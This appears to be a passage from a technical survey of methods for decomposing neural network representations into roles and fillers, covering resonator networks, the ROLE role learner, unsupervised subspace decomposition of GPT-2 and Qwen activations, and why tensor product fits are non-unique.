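On problems well below capacity, the network could also often find the right factors after 30% of the product's entries had changed sign. However, all these measurements used random codebooks of equal size. Capacity falls when one codebook is much larger than another, and correlated items require a different calculation of the weights in step 3. The codebooks for a trained network's vectors would probably differ greatly in size and contain correlated items.

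### Added noise and other improvements

A resonator network that doesn't settle may be stuck in a limit cycle, a loop of guesses that repeats forever. Random noise can break the loop. Karunaratne, Hersche and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Noise in Factorizers for Disentangling Distributed Representations*, simulated two ways of adding it:

- **Noise at every step:** The scores vary randomly, as they would on analogue memory chips.
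- **Noise at the start:** The codebook used to build each new guess has some randomly flipped entries, which stay the same throughout the search.

Both versions could handle at least 50 times as many combinations as the original. The version with flipped entries worked better with two factors, and the version with noise at every step worked better with four. Both versions also set low scores to zero, which the original does not do, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from noise.

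Restarting is a simpler remedy. In *Robot Arm Control via Cognitive Map Learners* (2026), the system stops after 50 iterations if the codebooks haven't all converged or the proposed arm position is a poor match, then restarts with random vectors for some of the guesses. *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!* (2025) uses a resonator network for a narrower job, turning the codes for whole numbers back into readable numbers.

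*Coupled Inference in Diffusion Models for Semantic Decomposition* (Yeung, Zakeri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the resonator's updates with diffusion, a process that removes noise from a vector in small steps. A separate process for each factor moves the guess for that factor towards the items in its codebook. Another term favours guesses whose product matches the given vector. With 1,000 entries and 100 iterations, the best versions handled about twice as many combinations as the original resonator network, and one version handled 5.38 times as many with five factors. The paper does not compare them with the noisy resonator networks, which had shown larger gains under a different definition of capacity.

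### Several products in one vector

The code for a picture with several objects is a sum of products, one for each object. Frady and colleagues tested such codes on pictures of one to three coloured digits. With ten digits, seven colours and nine positions, there are 630 possible objects and about 250 million possible pictures. They trained an ordinary neural network to turn each picture into a code of 500 numbers. The resonator network then settled on one object, subtracted its product from the code, and repeated the process on the remainder.

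As in explaining away, subtracting a wrong guess adds noise. Hersche, Opala and colleagues reduced this problem in *Decoding Superpositions of Bound Symbols Represented by Distributed Representations* by decoding several randomly altered copies of the vector at each step. For example, each copy can replace the zeros, where the products cancel, with a random +1 or −1. The decoder keeps the answer that best matches the original vector and subtracts less of it if the match is weak.

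They tested this on sums of products of two items, with 110 items in each codebook and vectors of 256 entries. Standard subtraction could reliably decode only one product, so it couldn't handle sums at all. Running more subtraction steps than there were products raised the limit to five. Combining subtraction with parallel copies raised it to eight with the same number of decoding runs.

None of these experiments factored a language model's activations. The researchers either constructed the codes directly or trained a network to produce them. A resonator network needs codebooks and a known multiplication rule, and a language model comes with neither. A TPR fit can supply filler and role vectors, but if there are only a few roles, the researcher can then unbind each one in turn without a search.

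Bronzini and colleagues trained their Hyperdimensional Probe to produce a code that does use elementwise multiplication. But its 2,996 words form only about 4.5 million pairs, so a computer could compare the code with all of them. This would also avoid one weakness of the original experiment, which used the right answer to help choose the key.

### Learning which role each word has

A researcher who knows the words in an input may still not know which roles the network gives them. Soulos and colleagues built a role learner, ROLE, for this case. It contains 50 role vectors with no assigned meaning. Its recurrent network reads the input and gives each word 50 weights that add up to 1. The word's role vector is the weighted average of the 50 vectors.

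Training adjusts this recurrent network along with the usual parts of a TPR fit. A penalty favours giving each word a single role. The target network stays fixed, so the penalty can't create structure in it.

On the network that translated SCAN commands, the researchers tested three versions of the learned roles by feeding the fitted vectors to the network's decoder:

| Roles | Accuracy |
|---|---|
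| Weighted averages of role vectors | 94.8% |
| Only the role with the largest weight | 81.7% |
| Only the role with the largest weight, with the TPR refitted | 92.4% |
| Best hand-made scheme (neighbouring words) | 44.0% |

The refitted version is the most informative. A weighted average can vary continuously, so the recurrent network could use it to pass along details about the rest of the command. A choice among 50 fixed roles can carry much less of this information, yet accuracy fell by only about two points.

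The learned roles had only numbers, so Soulos and colleagues looked for patterns in how ROLE assigned them. In *jump left after walk twice*, the last word before *after* has role 8 and the last word of the command has role 46. Role 17 appears only in commands that contain *after*. The researchers wrote these patterns as rules, which predicted every role correctly in 98.7% of new commands.

Some of these roles don't separate position from content. ROLE assigned role 30 only to the word *and*, so a good fit with this role isn't evidence of a general binding rule.

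ROLE revealed less about four sentence encoders. For InferSent, its error was only 7% lower than a bag-of-words scheme's, and for Skip-thought the bag-of-words scheme did slightly better. Soulos and colleagues concluded that they had found no evidence of structure in these vectors. They left transformers to future work because ROLE needs one vector for the whole input, whereas a transformer has one for each token.

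### Finding subspaces without labels

To use ROLE, you still have to know which words each vector represents. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) uses only the activation vectors. Its method is based on the idea that many features exclude each other. If the previous token is *the*, it can't also be *under*, so a network can store all the possible previous tokens in one small subspace with little risk of interference. Information that varies independently, such as the topic, should have a subspace at right angles to that one.

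Neighbour distance minimisation rotates the whole space and divides the rotated coordinates into blocks. It then adjusts the rotation to bring each vector as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within each block.

The simple sentences with 77 possible subjects and 77 possible objects show why this could work. A block that contains only the subject has 77 possible values, so nearly every sentence in a large sample has a close neighbour in that block. Close neighbours are rarer in a block that mixes subject and object, because it has up to 77 × 77 = 5,929 possible values. The method starts with small blocks and merges any two that remain strongly dependent on each other.

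In toy networks with known groups of features, the method recovered nearly the correct division. Huang and Hahn then tested it on GPT-2 Small, using five pieces of information whose location in the model's processing was already known. They replaced one subspace at a time with its values from a different input and measured how much the output changed. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effect was across subspaces. It is near 0 if all subspaces contribute equally and near 1 if a single subspace accounts for the whole effect.

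| Method | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Neighbour distance minimisation | 0.71 |
| Groups of sparse autoencoder features | 0.56 |
| Directions of greatest variance (better of two versions) | 0.38 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |

Huang and Hahn consider values above 0.6 satisfactory. Results varied across the five tests, and the groups of autoencoder features did better on two of them before adjusting for the size of the subspaces. The researchers chose the method's settings based on results from these same tests, so 0.71 is probably somewhat optimistic.

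The subspaces were often interpretable. At one occurrence of the word *a*, four of them encoded, respectively, the current word, the previous word (*under*), the position in the text (about 118) and the topic (licences and permission). Each usually encoded the same kind of information on other inputs.

Huang and Hahn tested larger models with texts that contradict what the models have learned. One text states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model then completes the same sentence. Qwen2.5-1.5B followed the text about 60% of the time. Replacing the values in one 256-dimensional subspace with those from a text about an invented person made the model always follow the text. A different subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected only the model's use of the text. Knowledge from the text and knowledge from training therefore seem to pass through partly separate subspaces,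 though the full mechanism is unknown.

These subspaces resemble roles, and their contents resemble fillers. But the method doesn't compare the contents of different subspaces, so it can't show that the network uses related vectors for *under* as the current word and *under* as the previous word. A researcher could test for such a relation by fitting a linear map from one subspace to the other on some words and checking it on the rest.

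The method would also miss codes that don't use separate subspaces, such as the onion code, in which every position shares the same directions. Its smallest blocks had 32 dimensions, so it may have combined variables that need only a few dimensions each into one block. Huang and Hahn also found no clear meaning for some of the smaller subspaces.

### Why many answers fit equally well

Even when a researcher supplies all the fillers and roles, equally good TPR fits can have different filler vectors, as noted earlier. The same is true of role vectors. Let A and B be any invertible matrices. Replace each filler vector f with Af, each role vector r with Br, and W with W(A ⊗ B)⁻¹, where A ⊗ B is the matrix that turns f ⊗ r into Af ⊗ Br. Then:

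W(A ⊗ B)⁻¹(Af ⊗ Br) = W(f ⊗ r)

Every pair still contributes the same vector, so the two versions fit equally well on every possible input, and more data can't help choose between them.

This makes the geometry of the fitted vectors hard to interpret. In their fits to language models, Zhang and McCoy used 256 filler dimensions for 82 words. Because there are more dimensions than words, the filler vectors can be linearly independent. If they are, a suitable matrix A can turn them into any other linearly independent set, including one in which all the words are orthogonal. Similarity between two filler vectors is therefore not evidence that the model treats the words as similar.

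The accuracy of a probe built by unbinding also depends partly on which of the equivalent fits training happens to find. In the earlier example, the probe chose *dogs* instead of *cats* because *dogs* had the longer filler vector. An equally good fit could have *cats* = [1, 0] and *dogs* = [0, 1]. The scores would then be 1 for *cats* and 0 for *dogs*, and the probe would correctly choose *cats*.

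Unknown roles add another ambiguity. The same matrix can have two descriptions:

*cats* ⊗ r₁ + *dogs* ⊗ r₂ = (*cats* + *dogs*) ⊗ r₁ + *dogs* ⊗ (r₂ − r₁)

The left side has one animal in each role. The right side has both animals in the first role and *dogs* again in a new role, r₂ − r₁. The algebra gives no reason to prefer the left side, so choosing it requires an extra assumption, such as a rule that each role holds one word.

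Every method here relies on some constraint of this kind. Resonator networks have fixed codebooks, and ROLE favours one role per word. Neighbour distance minimisation assumes orthogonal subspaces. Rotating the vectors within a subspace leaves all the distances unchanged, so the method can identify a subspace but not any particular direction inside it.

For role schemes, McCoy and colleagues suggest removing parts of a successful fit until any further removal reduces its accuracy. This would eliminate distinctions that the network doesn't make. But it wouldn't settle the choice between two equally small schemes that fit equally well, or remove the freedom to change A and B.
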